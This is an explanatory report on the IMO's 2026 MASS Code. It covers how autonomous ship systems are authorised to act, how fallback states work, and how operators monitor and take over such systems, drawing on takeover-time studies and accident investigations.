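# Operator trust in and control of autonomous ship systems that act without clear instruction

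## What an autonomous ship decides for itself

A maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, is a ship that can to some degree operate independently of human interaction. This includes both a fully crewed cargo ship whose software picks its turns around other traffic and a ship with nobody on board and a supervisor ashore. The main international rules are in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. The Code is voluntary for now, and its provisions use "should" where a binding text would use "shall".

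The IMO applies the term "autonomous" to processes and equipment. A process is autonomous if it is designed and verified to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, or carrying out the decision. So on the same ship, software may handle the lookout and the steering while an officer decides whether to turn. A function is remotely operated when a person controls it from outside the ship.

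News reports often sort ships into levels of autonomy. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) lists four, from decision support for a conventional crew to full autonomy. The Code's definitions do not include these levels. A supervisor would learn little from a ship's level, because the split between people and software can change during a voyage.

Under the Code's preamble, a ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that people on board would otherwise perform. Extra automation alone does not make a ship a MASS, but "augments" is loose enough that many modern bridges could arguably meet the test. In practice, the flag state's maritime administration decides, because the Code applies where that administration judges the other rules impracticable or insufficient.

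### One change of course

An imaginary 80-metre container coaster trades between ports in two neighbouring countries with four people on board, including the master. It has an autonomous navigation system, which can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. Tonight a remote operator supervises the navigation from a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. The crew look after the machinery and the cargo.

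The coaster is heading north at 10 knots. Its radar picks up another ship six nautical miles off, 45 degrees to starboard of the bow, heading west at the same speed. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide in about 25 minutes.

The navigation system first works out where both ships are and how they are moving. Radar gives the other ship's range and bearing. The other ship's own broadcasts give its identity, course and speed, and cameras may confirm its type. A satellite receiver and a gyrocompass give the coaster's position and heading. Software merges these data into one track for the other ship, projects it forward and finds that the distance at closest approach is near zero.

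The system then decides what to do. When two power-driven ships cross, the international collision regulations (COLREG) require the one with the other on its starboard side, here the coaster, to keep out of the way. The system compares possible manoeuvres and chooses a 30-degree turn to starboard, which, if made at once, takes the coaster behind the other ship with about a mile and a half to spare. IMO expects such a decision to be timely, to stay within safe operating limits and not to create a new situation of intolerable risk. If there were a shoal to starboard, slowing down might be better. The Code is technology neutral, so the same expectations apply whether a programmer wrote the avoidance rules by hand or a model learned them from data.

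Finally, the navigation system passes the new heading to a heading controller, which compares it with the gyrocompass reading and calculates a rudder angle. The controller sends that order to the steering gear, the (usually hydraulic) machinery that turns the rudder, and a sensor reports the actual angle back. If the system had chosen to slow down, it would have sent a speed order to the propulsion controls, which change the engine's revolutions or the pitch of the propeller blades.

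The Code's navigation chapter covers only planning the voyage and executing and monitoring the route. For steering gear and engines, the Code mostly relies on SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, with some additions. A supervisor needs to know about this boundary because the steering gear acts on any valid order it receives, which can come from the navigation system, the bridge wheel or a local control panel next to the steering gear.

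Meanwhile, the remote operator can watch the traffic picture and either let the turn go ahead or override it. Overriding means taking control of a function that is under autonomous or remote operation. The crew can do the same from the bridge if control lies there, but IMO does not want two locations to be able to control the ship at once. The master is responsible for the ship throughout and should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

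A master may work from ashore, but should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Taken literally, this means a crewless ship should have a master on board once it rescues survivors from the water, even though the Code's rescue chapter foresees those survivors talking to the remote operations centre. Presumably nobody meant the rule to apply there, but the text makes no exception.

### Sailing inside the limits, and leaving them

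The Code has two terms for these "specified conditions". The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a single system works as intended, and it covers internal faults, such as a failed component, as well as weather and geography. The operational envelope describes what the ship as a whole can and cannot do: where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, with what radio or satellite coverage, and with which tasks done by people. These limits can be quite concrete. For example, IMO suggests in an annex a cap on the number of other ships within six nautical miles.

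Suppose the coaster's cameras need two miles of visibility, and fog cuts it to one. The cameras are now outside their design domain, but the radar still works, and the ship can stay within its envelope by navigating by radar alone at reduced speed. The ship is then in a degraded state.

Now the radar fails as well. The coaster can no longer stay within its envelope and should enter a fallback state that its designers defined beforehand. It might slow down until it has just enough speed to steer, or it might anchor. There can be several fallback states for different situations. If the chosen one does not hold, for instance because the anchor drags, contingency plans apply. Under the Code, a system is in an unsafe state if faults have pushed it out of the envelope and it has not reached any fallback state.

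A ship in a fallback state has not necessarily stopped, and its engine may well be running, since holding position in a current takes thrust. The Code is also not quite consistent in its use of the term. Its chapter on system design applies "fallback state" to systems that keep going at a reduced performance level, which would be a degraded state in the chapter on operations. The operations chapter's usage is more helpful, but anyone reading a particular ship's documents should check which one the author meant.

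### Four meanings of "acting without instruction"

Suppose a remote operator finds a coastal ship already turning to starboard, though nobody at the operator's desk ordered the turn. People will say that the ship acted on its own, but they could mean quite different things by that.

The turn may be a choice within delegated authority. Nobody ordered this particular turn, but the master approved the voyage plan, the plan has limits of allowable deviation, and the ship's approved documents give collision avoidance to the software. IMO uses the word "agent" for whoever or whatever performs or supervises a control action, human or software, and asks for a description of which agent has which function. In this sense the instruction exists; someone gave it weeks earlier and in general terms. (How to draw those terms up is the subject of the next section.)

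The ship's action may also be a predefined fallback response. For example, the coaster's designers may have decided that it turns out of the traffic lane and slows down if the satellite link drops. The system then carries out a set action, which someone should have been able to test in advance, instead of weighing up the traffic as it did before. Under the Code, the ship should be able to notify both the crew and the remote operators when it enters a fallback state. With the link down, however, that message cannot reach the shore by the usual route. The people on the bridge know what the ship is doing, while the remote operator has only a frozen picture and whatever indication the centre gives of the state of the link. I expect lost links to cause a good share of the surprises ashore, and supervisors should expect this too.

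Sometimes a person did give the order, but the operator does not know who. An officer on the bridge may have taken control a minute ago, or a colleague at another desk may have sent a command to the wrong ship. IMO tries to prevent this by saying that the present control location should be clearly visible both ashore and on board, and that data should come only from authorised, authenticated sources. These measures help, but a remote operator who knows that the bridge has control still cannot tell from that which person or program there sent the order. A command can also pass every authentication check without the supervising operator knowing about it.

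Finally, there may be a fault or an intrusion. The Code defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause something to fail. For example, a valve in the steering gear may stick and turn the rudder without an order. An intrusion is interference by an outsider, and the Code calls for means of detecting it. The Code also describes a less obvious problem, systemic failure, in which every component may be working to its specification but they interact in a way nobody foresaw.

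These meanings can overlap, which makes them hard to tell apart. If a false radar echo leads the navigation system to avoid a ship that does not exist, the decision is within the system's authority and correct on the data it had, but the cause is a fault. If an intruder has stolen a valid password, the result looks like a command from an unknown colleague. The rudder moves the same way in all of these cases, so the action remains unexplained until the operators can trace it to a command, a rule or a known fault.

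### Status and timetable of the Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session, held from 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Its additional rules for autonomy and remote operation are voluntary. Ships that follow them must still comply with SOLAS and the other mandatory conventions, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

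The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, which MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* summarizes as large cargo ships that trade internationally. The coaster qualifies if it has a gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, of at least 500. IMO only invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries, other government ships on non-commercial service, and passenger ships. The supervisor of a self-steering ferry therefore has to rely on national rules.

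The next step is an experience-building phase. DNV, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and surveys them, says in its summary *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that this phase will collect information on how owners use these ships, including operational data, data formats and who can access the data. IMO then plans to start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. On this timetable the voluntary period would last five and a half years, but DNV adds that 2032 is the earliest date and that the committee may have to revisit the timetable.

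DNV also reports that the mandatory code does not have to wait for the experience-building phase to finish. This seems like a weakness in the plan, because governments could settle the rules on human oversight before they have much evidence of how well that oversight works. Still, there are good reasons not to let data-gathering delay binding rules indefinitely.

The committee's December session, MSC 112, will run from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's letter of invitation to member states, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). IMO has announced that the committee will re-establish a working group at that session, which will develop a framework for the experience-building phase. Schuler expects the phase to begin this year, but with no framework in place before mid-December, much data is unlikely to arrive before 2027.

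### How many people are still on board

Most autonomous ships still depend heavily on people, and few sail without a crew. IMO describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with a growing number in successful trials. Schuler reports that the trials are taking place in several regions, mainly on shorter routes between ports. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, writes that the industry's attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president at ABS, another classification society, and so has a commercial interest in the field, though if anything that interest would favour fully unmanned ships.

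None of them names a ship or gives a crew size, so they don't support a typical number, and the Code does not set one either. Under the Code, each ship has a minimum safe manning document, which states whether a person on board or a remote operator fills each role. A remote operations centre has such a document for each ship it operates, and a centre with several ships also needs a master plan for its watches. Staffing numbers have to allow for fatigue, hours of rest and emergencies as well as routine operation.

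Judging the coaster's supervision means knowing how many remote operators are on watch and how many other ships they are looking after, as well as that four people are on board. IMO gives the example of a centre approved to control one ship. If the company adds a second, the assumptions behind that approval may need another review, even though nothing on board the first ship has changed.

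## Deciding in advance what the system may do without asking

When the coaster turns without an order from the desk, the operators need to know whether it had permission. That depends on documents written and approved before the voyage. If those documents are vague, the operators can argue for weeks without settling whether the turn was allowed.

The central document is the approved concept of operations, which describes how the ship will sail and who or what performs each function. IMO bases the whole approval process on it. The company seeking approval submits it, and the flag state's administration uses it to assess every step. A description of it goes into the record attached to the ship's safety certificate. Software should do only what the concept of operations provides for.

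### Functions, modes and tasks

A mode of operation is a way of running the ship's functions autonomously or remotely, with or without people on board. A ship can change mode between phases of a voyage. For each mode, the concept of operations should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or program performs them, and who supervises. It should also give the locations of all of these and identify the other people and systems that take part. The certificate record has a table for this information, with separate entries for each voyage phase.

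On the coaster, the open-water entry for collision avoidance might list the navigation system as performing it and the remote operator as supervising. The harbour entry might list the officer on the bridge, with the master supervising. The system would then have authority to make a turn in open water at midnight, but not to make the same turn in the harbour at six in the morning. The document should therefore also include the criteria for changing mode, and anyone who judges the turn later needs to know exactly when the mode changed.

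The more detailed task allocation summary divides tasks between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. IMO wants enough detail in it for the administration to evaluate the operators' workload. It also informs decisions on crew size and training. A supervisor should probably read the abnormal and emergency parts first, because a ship is most likely to surprise its operators in those situations.

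Even a complete set of these documents can leave unclear whether the system may act without asking. "Performed by the navigation system, supervised by the remote operator" could describe a system that turns the ship without telling the operator or one that waits for permission. IMO's framework for the concept of operations has no field for recording the difference. Class labels don't help much either. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) explains that DNV has four notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships (navigation, engineering, operations and safety), each with one qualifier for the mode and one for the control location. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) is still investigating whether to write a recommendation on implementing the concept of operations, according to its *MASS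 (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*. For now, each company has to specify for itself when the system must ask first.

Ramidi (2026), in *The MASS Code*, suggests that companies draw up a "decision-responsibility map" for every critical function, showing who may change the voyage plan, override the system, declare a communications emergency or authorise operation in a degraded mode. The article is an opinion piece and gives no example of a ship that has tried this. But such a map would take little work to make, and it would complement a table of what the software may do.

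Companies also have to keep these documents up to date, and should re-evaluate the concept of operations whenever the hardware, software, operation or management of the ship or the remote operations centre changes. A software update that makes the system turn earlier or more sharply would be easy to overlook, because it moves no task from a person to a machine. But the operator would then be watching a ship that behaves differently from the one the administration approved.

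### The master and the voyage plan

Before the navigation system can use a voyage plan or any modification to it, the master has to approve it and verify that it is correct. IMO says that using a plan without the master's approval "should not be possible". IMO only expects systems that develop their own plans to present them in a form that the master can approve, which is a weaker requirement. It would be odd to trust a plan more because software wrote it, so companies should block the use of unapproved plans in both cases.

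Once under way, the system should alert the master if circumstances require a departure from the plan. Whether a maneuver counts as a departure depends on the plan's limits of allowable deviation. If the coaster makes its 30-degree turn for the westbound ship and holds the new heading until the two are closest, about 20 minutes later, it will be roughly 1.7 nautical miles to the right of its planned track. That is within the approved plan if the limit is two miles, but outside it if the limit is one mile.

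The Code does not specify what happens then. The system should alert the master, but an alert is not a request for permission, and the collision regulations require the coaster to keep clear whether or not the master replies. A reasonable reading is that the system may leave the track temporarily to avoid a collision but needs approval for a new route. The company should put this reading in writing, because the opposite reading is also possible.

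### Four grades of authority

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) summarises a scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens for how freely a machine may act. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no assistance to one that makes every decision without human input. Ten levels are a lot to remember on a night watch, and four grades cover most of the practical differences: the system acts silently, acts and announces it, proposes an action and waits, or never acts. These four terms do not come from the Code.

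To choose a grade, the company has to compare the harm of a wrong action with the harm of a late one. In the encounter with the westbound ship, an immediate turn gives a passing distance of about 1.5 miles, and each minute of delay reduces it by about 110 metres. If the remote operator needs three minutes to approve the turn, the ships still pass nearly 1.4 miles apart, so waiting does little harm. If the other vessel is instead a small boat on the same course and speed, and the radar picks it up only at 1.5 miles, a collision is about six minutes away. An immediate turn then gives a passing distance of 0.4 miles, and waiting three minutes cuts that in half.

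Acting silently suits corrections that are small, frequent and easy to reverse, such as the rudder movements that hold a heading. An alert for each one would bury the important alerts, and the IMO wants as few alerts as possible. The system should still log its silent actions. It may silently compensate for a growing fault, for example by using more and more rudder to keep a straight course. Limiting the size of silent corrections helps reduce this risk.

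If the ship loses safety margin while the system waits for the operator, as with the small boat, the system should act and announce. It should give its reason and intended course, ideally before the rudder moves, so that the operator can judge whether to override. This only works if the operator can take over in the time left. People also learn to ignore announcements when they hear a stream of routine ones.

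Having the system propose an action and wait for approval makes sense when there is plenty of time and a mistake would be serious, or when the decision depends on something the sensors cannot detect, such as what a pilot has just agreed by radio. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists five ways an encounter with a hazard can go: the operator approves the system's proposal, the operator rejects it, the system detects the hazard but has no proposal, only the operator detects the hazard, or neither does. Asking for permission helps in the first two cases but does nothing about a hazard that the system misses. It also requires someone ready to answer, and the review describes some remote operators as on standby until the system calls them. Every proposal therefore needs a deadline and a default action if no one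 answers.

The last grade, never act, is for actions that the ship can do without for the moment and that could injure someone the system cannot detect. Under an IMO rule of this type, machinery should not start autonomously or remotely while authorised people on board are operating or servicing it. A software setting alone is a weaker way to enforce this than physically isolating the machinery.

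A table for the coaster could look like this. The figures are illustrative, and a real company would take its own from a risk assessment.

| Action | Time available | Harm if the action is wrong | Grade | Limits and defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small collision-avoidance turn in open water | Minutes | Lost time, or a new close encounter | Act and announce | Up to 40 degrees, within two miles of the planned track, never towards shallow water |
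| Large departure from the route | Usually half an hour or more | Grounding, or leaving the operational envelope | Propose and wait | Master approves; with no answer in ten minutes, the ship slows down and stays within its limits |
| Speed change in port | Seconds to minutes | Hitting the quay, or wash that strains other ships' moorings | Slowing down: act and announce. Speeding up: propose and wait | Keep enough speed to steer; with no answer, do not speed up |
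| Starting a thruster (a propeller that pushes the ship sideways) alongside | As long as necessary | Injury to a diver or boat crew, broken mooring lines | Never act | A person on board checks the water and the lines, then starts it |
| Restarting after a blackout (loss of electrical power) at sea | Minutes, or less near land | Unexpected thrust, or reconnecting power to a fault | Electricity and steering: act and announce. Propulsion: propose and wait | Nothing restarts while people are working on it; with no answer, the ship drifts or anchors |

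The blackout needs two grades because restoring power and restarting propulsion are separate actions. Conventional ships already start a standby or emergency generator automatically, and the coaster cannot steer for long without power. But if the controls still hold the speed order from before the blackout, automatically restarting propulsion sends the ship ahead on traffic information that is several minutes old. On the coaster, people on the bridge can approve the propulsion restart. A crewless ship whose satellite equipment has also lost power cannot contact anyone for approval, so its company may have to let it restore some thrust automatically.

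With such a table, an investigator can tell whether an action was permitted. A permitted action can still be wrong, such as a turn to avoid a false radar echo, in which case the investigator should check the sensors. If the coaster exceeds its authority by turning 60 degrees to miss a boat, it may have saved a life, and the investigator should review the table.

### When the instructions are unclear

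Suppose the bridge orders 6 knots and a remote operator then orders 10. Since only one location should hold control, the system can reject the order from the location that doesn't. The conflict is harder to resolve when both instructions are valid. The master may have asked for a slower passage while the approved plan still has the old arrival time. Or the system that monitors the ship's stability may suggest a turn to port to reduce rolling while the collision regulations call for a turn to starboard.

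IMO wants the navigation system to coordinate with the ship's other systems so that they do not issue conflicting commands, but it does not rank the systems. Among people, it asks for clear lines of authority and preserves the master's overriding authority. A company could build on this by ranking the master's orders first, then those of whoever holds control, then the approved plan, and last the system's own optimization for fuel or comfort. If the ranking doesn't settle a conflict, the system should follow the last clear instruction for as long as that is safe, show the operator both orders and ask which to follow. It also needs a deadline for switching to a cautious default if the operator doesn't answer.

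The collision regulations raise a different problem because they leave a lot to judgement. Suppose another ship approaches from the coaster's port side at the same speed, three miles away. The other ship has to keep clear, and the coaster should hold its course and speed. The coaster may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The regulations give no distance for either point. The company could decide that the system asks the operator at three miles, about 13 minutes before a collision, and acts at 1.5 miles, about six minutes before. These distances will sometimes be wrong, but the operator will know them in advance.

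*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system for use between an alert and a human override. An AI model that processes images and text either proposes one cautious manoeuvre, with a brief reason, or abstains, and the operator can override it immediately. The system is meant to give the operator more time to respond, so that one person might eventually supervise several ships. The evaluation covered only one ship, and the paper's survey of earlier work found no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several in realistic conditions.

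If the system abstains, the coaster carries on at 10 knots, so abstaining is not necessarily cautious. Slowing down can also be risky. If the ship on the port side is about to pass behind the coaster, slowing the coaster may put it in that ship's path. A company therefore needs a default for each type of encounter, rather than a single rule to slow down when in doubt.

### Can a master answer for decisions too fast to review?

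Suppose the radar picks up a boat late, the navigation system commits to a turn within two seconds, and the turn puts the coaster in the path of a third ship. The master, who is responsible throughout, first learns of the turn when the system announces it. It seems unfair to make the master answer for that choice.

Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but objects that blaming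 them hides the choices of designers, managers and regulators.

IMO's reply is that the people in charge must have real control. They should have ample time and sufficient information to take over, a simple and immediate means of override, and the ability to verify the system's decisions "as appropriate". They should also always be prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, thinks this seems to contradict the definition of "autonomous" and questions whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice. She was working from an advanced draft, but the adopted text has the same tension. A system can decide without human intervention while a human remains able to intervene, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. But her doubt is justified for a two-second decision,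 because a person cannot review the turn beforehand and can only correct it afterwards.

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, distinguishes between the master's operational responsibility, the accountability of those who design and deploy the software, and legal liability. He warns of a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to carry out that responsibility. He wants IMO's experience-building phase to test attempted overrides under time pressure, and expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine voyages.

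This distinction answers much of the objection. The master can fairly be held accountable for the slower, earlier decisions, such as approving the plan, accepting the mode and letting the system act unasked in those waters. Accountability for the two-second choice itself belongs mostly with those who designed the system, set its limits and approved it. But holding the master accountable for the earlier decisions is fair only if the master could have refused, and many masters will join a ship whose concept of operations was finished long ago. A company could let the master lower any grade for a voyage, for instance from acting and announcing to proposing and waiting, but never raise one. The Code has no such rule, although it would fit the master's overriding authority. A master who lowers a grade must also make sure that someone is there to answer the system's proposals, because otherwise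 an encounter like the one with the small boat at 1.5 miles becomes more dangerous.

A fair division of responsibility would not determine who pays or who faces prosecution. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's commentary *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), the Code does not allocate liability, and the existing liability conventions assume a human master in command and a crew on board. The firm suggests that charterparties and other shipping contracts may settle some open questions. A contract between companies would not necessarily protect the master, who could meet every expectation in the Code and still face a claim under national law.

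## Watching the system and taking over in time

Letting the system act and announce its actions is safe only if the operator notices the announcements and can take control in time. Unannounced actions are harder to catch because the operator has to spot them on the displays. Takeover time runs from an alert, or from the moment when someone needs to act, until a human has effective control. For an unannounced action, it includes the time before anyone notices.

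### What the display has to show

Suppose the coaster begins to turn to starboard at night, with no alert and no order from the remote operator. An officer on the bridge would feel the ship heel and see the lights ahead move to port. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack such physical cues and so depend more on their technical systems.

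To work out what caused the turn, the remote operator needs to see the current mode, where the ship is being controlled from, the system's next intended manoeuvre, the commanded and actual rudder and thrust, the link quality, and how close the ship is to the limits of its operational envelope.

The mode shows whether the navigation system may turn the ship by itself in these waters, and the control location shows whether the order could have come from the bridge. The intended manoeuvre is probably the most useful item, because it tells the operator about a turn before it starts. If the system draws its next heading on the chart a minute before it moves the rudder, the operator has an extra minute to object. A turn probably came from the navigation system if it matches the drawn line, and from somewhere else if there is no line.

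Comparing commanded with actual values helps the operator tell an order from a fault. If the commanded rudder angle is 10 degrees to starboard and the sensor also reads 10 degrees, the steering gear is following an order, and the operator has to find out who or what sent it. If the command is zero and the rudder is at 10 degrees, the fault is probably in the steering gear or its sensor. If both are at zero while the heading changes, the cause could be wind, current, a thruster or a faulty compass. A display that shows only the commanded angle would look normal if a valve had stuck. The same comparison works for thrust, using ordered and actual engine revolutions or propeller pitch.

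These values go out of date when the link is delayed or lost. A rudder angle from 40 seconds ago looks just like a current one, so the display should show the age of the data as well as the signal strength. A running display of the margin to each limit of the envelope is more useful than a warning light. An operator who sees that visibility is 2.3 miles and falling, with a limit of 2.0, has time to prepare.

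IMO's chapter on remote operations explicitly includes three of these items: remote operators should know the status of the link, which systems they can control and where control currently lies, and when conditions deviate from the envelope. The last is weaker than a running margin, since it only requires notice that the ship has crossed a limit. For the other items, the chapter calls only for "sufficient and accurate data", so a supervisor should check that the actual screen shows the intended manoeuvre and the paired values.

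### What should raise an alert

Nobody can stare at rudder angles all night, so the ship also needs alerts. IMO bases chapter 13 of the Code on bridge alert management, an existing standard that ranks alerts by urgency. An alarm calls for immediate attention and action, for example, while a caution only makes the watchkeeper aware of something. The chapter adds examples of alerts for autonomous and remote operation:

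- The ship enters a fallback state, or the system recognizes that it needs to.
- The ship is leaving its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state.
- Equipment fails in a way that affects the ship's autonomous or remote functions or significantly increases the risk, such as the loss of a backup.
- A critical system leaves its design domain or is about to.
- Something fails at the remote operations centre, such as the power, a workstation, the communications or the software.

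The coaster's unordered turn might not trigger any of these. If a colleague has sent a valid command to the wrong ship, all the equipment is working and the ship may be well inside its envelope. The alert to the master about a departure from the voyage plan may come too late to help. At 10 knots, a ship that turns 30 degrees off course takes 24 minutes to get two miles from its planned track.

A company should therefore add a mismatch alert that sounds when the heading, speed or rudder changes in a way not explained by the plan, an announced manoeuvre or an order from the present control location. The Code allows this, since its list contains only examples. The company should set the threshold carefully, because waves alone change a ship's heading.

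In Chapter 13, IMO also asks for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. Operators should be able to acknowledge or silence an alert only at the workstation in charge of the task. Other workstations may display the alert, and they should show what has been done about it at the first. The master should receive alerts at all times. Taken literally, this could keep the coaster's master awake all night, so the company has to decide which alerts sound in the master's cabin and which can be shown on a screen for later.

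If an emergency alarm goes off, designated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. Because only one location may hold control at a time, the company should decide in advance who takes it.

Two provisions deal with centres that look after several ships. Under the first, a workstation that presents alerts for several ships should be able to sort them by ship and pass those for selected ships to another workstation. Passing alerts on only helps if someone is at the other workstation. Under the second, any abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm. This is sensible because a satellite failure or a bad software update could affect every ship at once, which is when a single operator is least able to cope.

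### Why people watch reliable automation badly

Suppose the coaster's system makes one questionable turn in a thousand hours. An operator on eight-hour watches will see one about every 125 watches. On nearly all watches, careful checking finds nothing, and the operator's attention wanders. More reliable software makes this worse, because the operator gets even less practice at spotting problems and handling the ship.

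Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, describe it as widely accepted that people supervise highly automated systems poorly. They explain that attention drifts from a task that doesn't need constant interaction, and that people can't instantly regain awareness once it has faded.

Accident investigators have reached a similar view. In the 2024 annual report of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), published in July 2025, the chief inspector called for a radical rethink of the role of human watchkeepers. "Humans do not make good monitors", the chief inspector wrote, adding that under-stimulated people find other things to do (reproduced in *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*, International Institute of Marine Surveying). Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*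 (2025) quotes a further remark that watchkeepers are often "reluctant to use system alert functions". MAIB plans to examine this reluctance in future investigations.

These remarks are an investigator's judgement, not a measurement. The statement cites four collisions, and only one, between the Scot Carrier and the Karin Høj, had a full MAIB report that blamed poor watchkeeping. Two were still under investigation, and one had only a preliminary assessment. This evidence comes from conventional ships, but there is little reason to expect better from a remote operator, who has no windows and cannot feel the deck move. The reluctance to use alerts may matter even more ashore, where the operator has fewer other sources of information.

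The usual remedy for inattention is a watch alarm, which sounds if the watchkeeper does not respond at set intervals. The prawn trawler Crystal Stream had one when it struck an underwater obstruction in a Scottish loch just after midnight on 6 June 2025, but the alarm was not operating and had no connection to the autopilot, according to IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026). MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Crystal Stream (LH 147)* (2026) reports that the skipper was alone on watch and highly likely fatigued. After an earlier accident to another ship, the BBC Marmara, MAIB had urged owners to review their use of lookouts and watch alarms.

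Even a working watch alarm only proves that someone is awake enough to press a button. Asking a remote operator a simple question about the ship, such as its next planned heading, might be a better test of attention. IMO says companies should design watchkeeping duties to maintain "operational attentiveness".

Another option is to stop asking people to watch during the quiet hours. In MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), Kalevi Tervo of ABB says there is an "automation sweet spot" when little is changing, for example in good weather on the open sea. An electronic lookout could then keep watch while the crew rests, and the bridge could be unattended under certain conditions. ABB sells marine automation and stands to gain from this idea, but the idea does address the problem of boredom. The drawback is that whoever has to take over may be in bed when they are needed.

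### How long a takeover takes

Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. From the master's point of view, the ship had been running autonomously until then. The masters estimated that they need an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances to reach the bridge and understand the situation. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for routine circumstances. More experienced masters did not give shorter estimates. At 12 knots, a ship covers more than half a nautical mile in 2.9 minutes.

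The survey also asked how much time had been available. In their most recent emergency call, the masters had 10.3 minutes on average and used 3.2. In their most stressful one, they had 8.1 and used 3.1. An average margin of five minutes can hide cases in which time ran out. The figures also rely on memory, and Wróbel and colleagues concede that their sample is hardly representative. Part of the delay is the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator doesn't have to make. The coaster's master, though, is on board and may well be asleep, so the survey applies quite directly there.

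It also suggests that alarms are a poor substitute for a colleague. Among 37 of the most stressful calls, the masters rated the officer's handover as effective in 27, but the bridge alarms as effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. If nobody is on the coaster's bridge, the master at first has only the alarm to go on. It should therefore include what a good officer would report: what is happening, what the system has already done and how much time is left.

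Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested remote supervision in a simulator with 32 gamers and navigators. Participants supervised one vessel or three, monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes, had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, and worked with or without a decision-support system. Each participant intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected the event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to detect the event and take over.

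Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators outperformed the other group. The length of monitoring affected boredom, but this had only minor effects on performance.

The experiment tested five factors with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, or about one participant per combination if participants were spread evenly. That is enough participants for a rough comparison of one vessel with three, but too few to learn much about a specific combination, such as three vessels and 20 seconds without decision support. The result on boredom is only mildly reassuring, because half an hour is a small part of a watch and people in a simulator expect something to happen.

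A ship also travels only a short distance in these time windows. At 12 knots (6.2 metres per second), an 80-metre ship covers about 123 metres, or about one and a half ship lengths, in 20 seconds and about 370 metres, or about four and a half lengths, in 60 seconds.

After an operator takes over, the ship still needs room to respond. Suppose an unordered turn has pointed it at a shoal 600 metres away, and it needs 250 metres to turn clear once the rudder is over. That leaves 350 metres, or 57 seconds at 12 knots, to notice the problem, understand it, take control and get an order to the rudder. Wróbel and colleagues mention studies in which takeover took around 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room. An operator watching this ship therefore has a fair chance of turning it in time, but a master who has to come from a cabin has almost none.

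More recent studies add little about how fast supervisors react. In a trial for *Foundation models on the bridge*, five people, three of whom had never driven a boat, played captains supervising several autonomous ferries. They went to a control station when the system detected an anomaly (a diver's flag on a buoy), so this did not test whether they would have noticed a problem unprompted. The trial was meant to improve the prototype and was too small for statistics. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) showed supervisors videos of four encounters, along with explanations of the system's manoeuvres, but deliberately did not assess how fast they reacted.

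All of these times apply only if the link works. If it fails, the remote operator cannot take over. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways and concluded that a total loss of the data connection remains a critical concern. It says a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless there is a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. The four people on board the coaster don't meet that requirement if they are all in the engine room or asleep.

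### One operator, several ships

Much of the possible saving in labour depends on one person looking after several ships. Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), assumes that remote supervisors will monitor several ships at once. Man and Persson, who study remote operations centres for electric ferries, say that operators may have to do so. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* notes that one master may also oversee more than one ship. IMO's chapters on alerts, manning and remote operations set no maximum number of ships per person.

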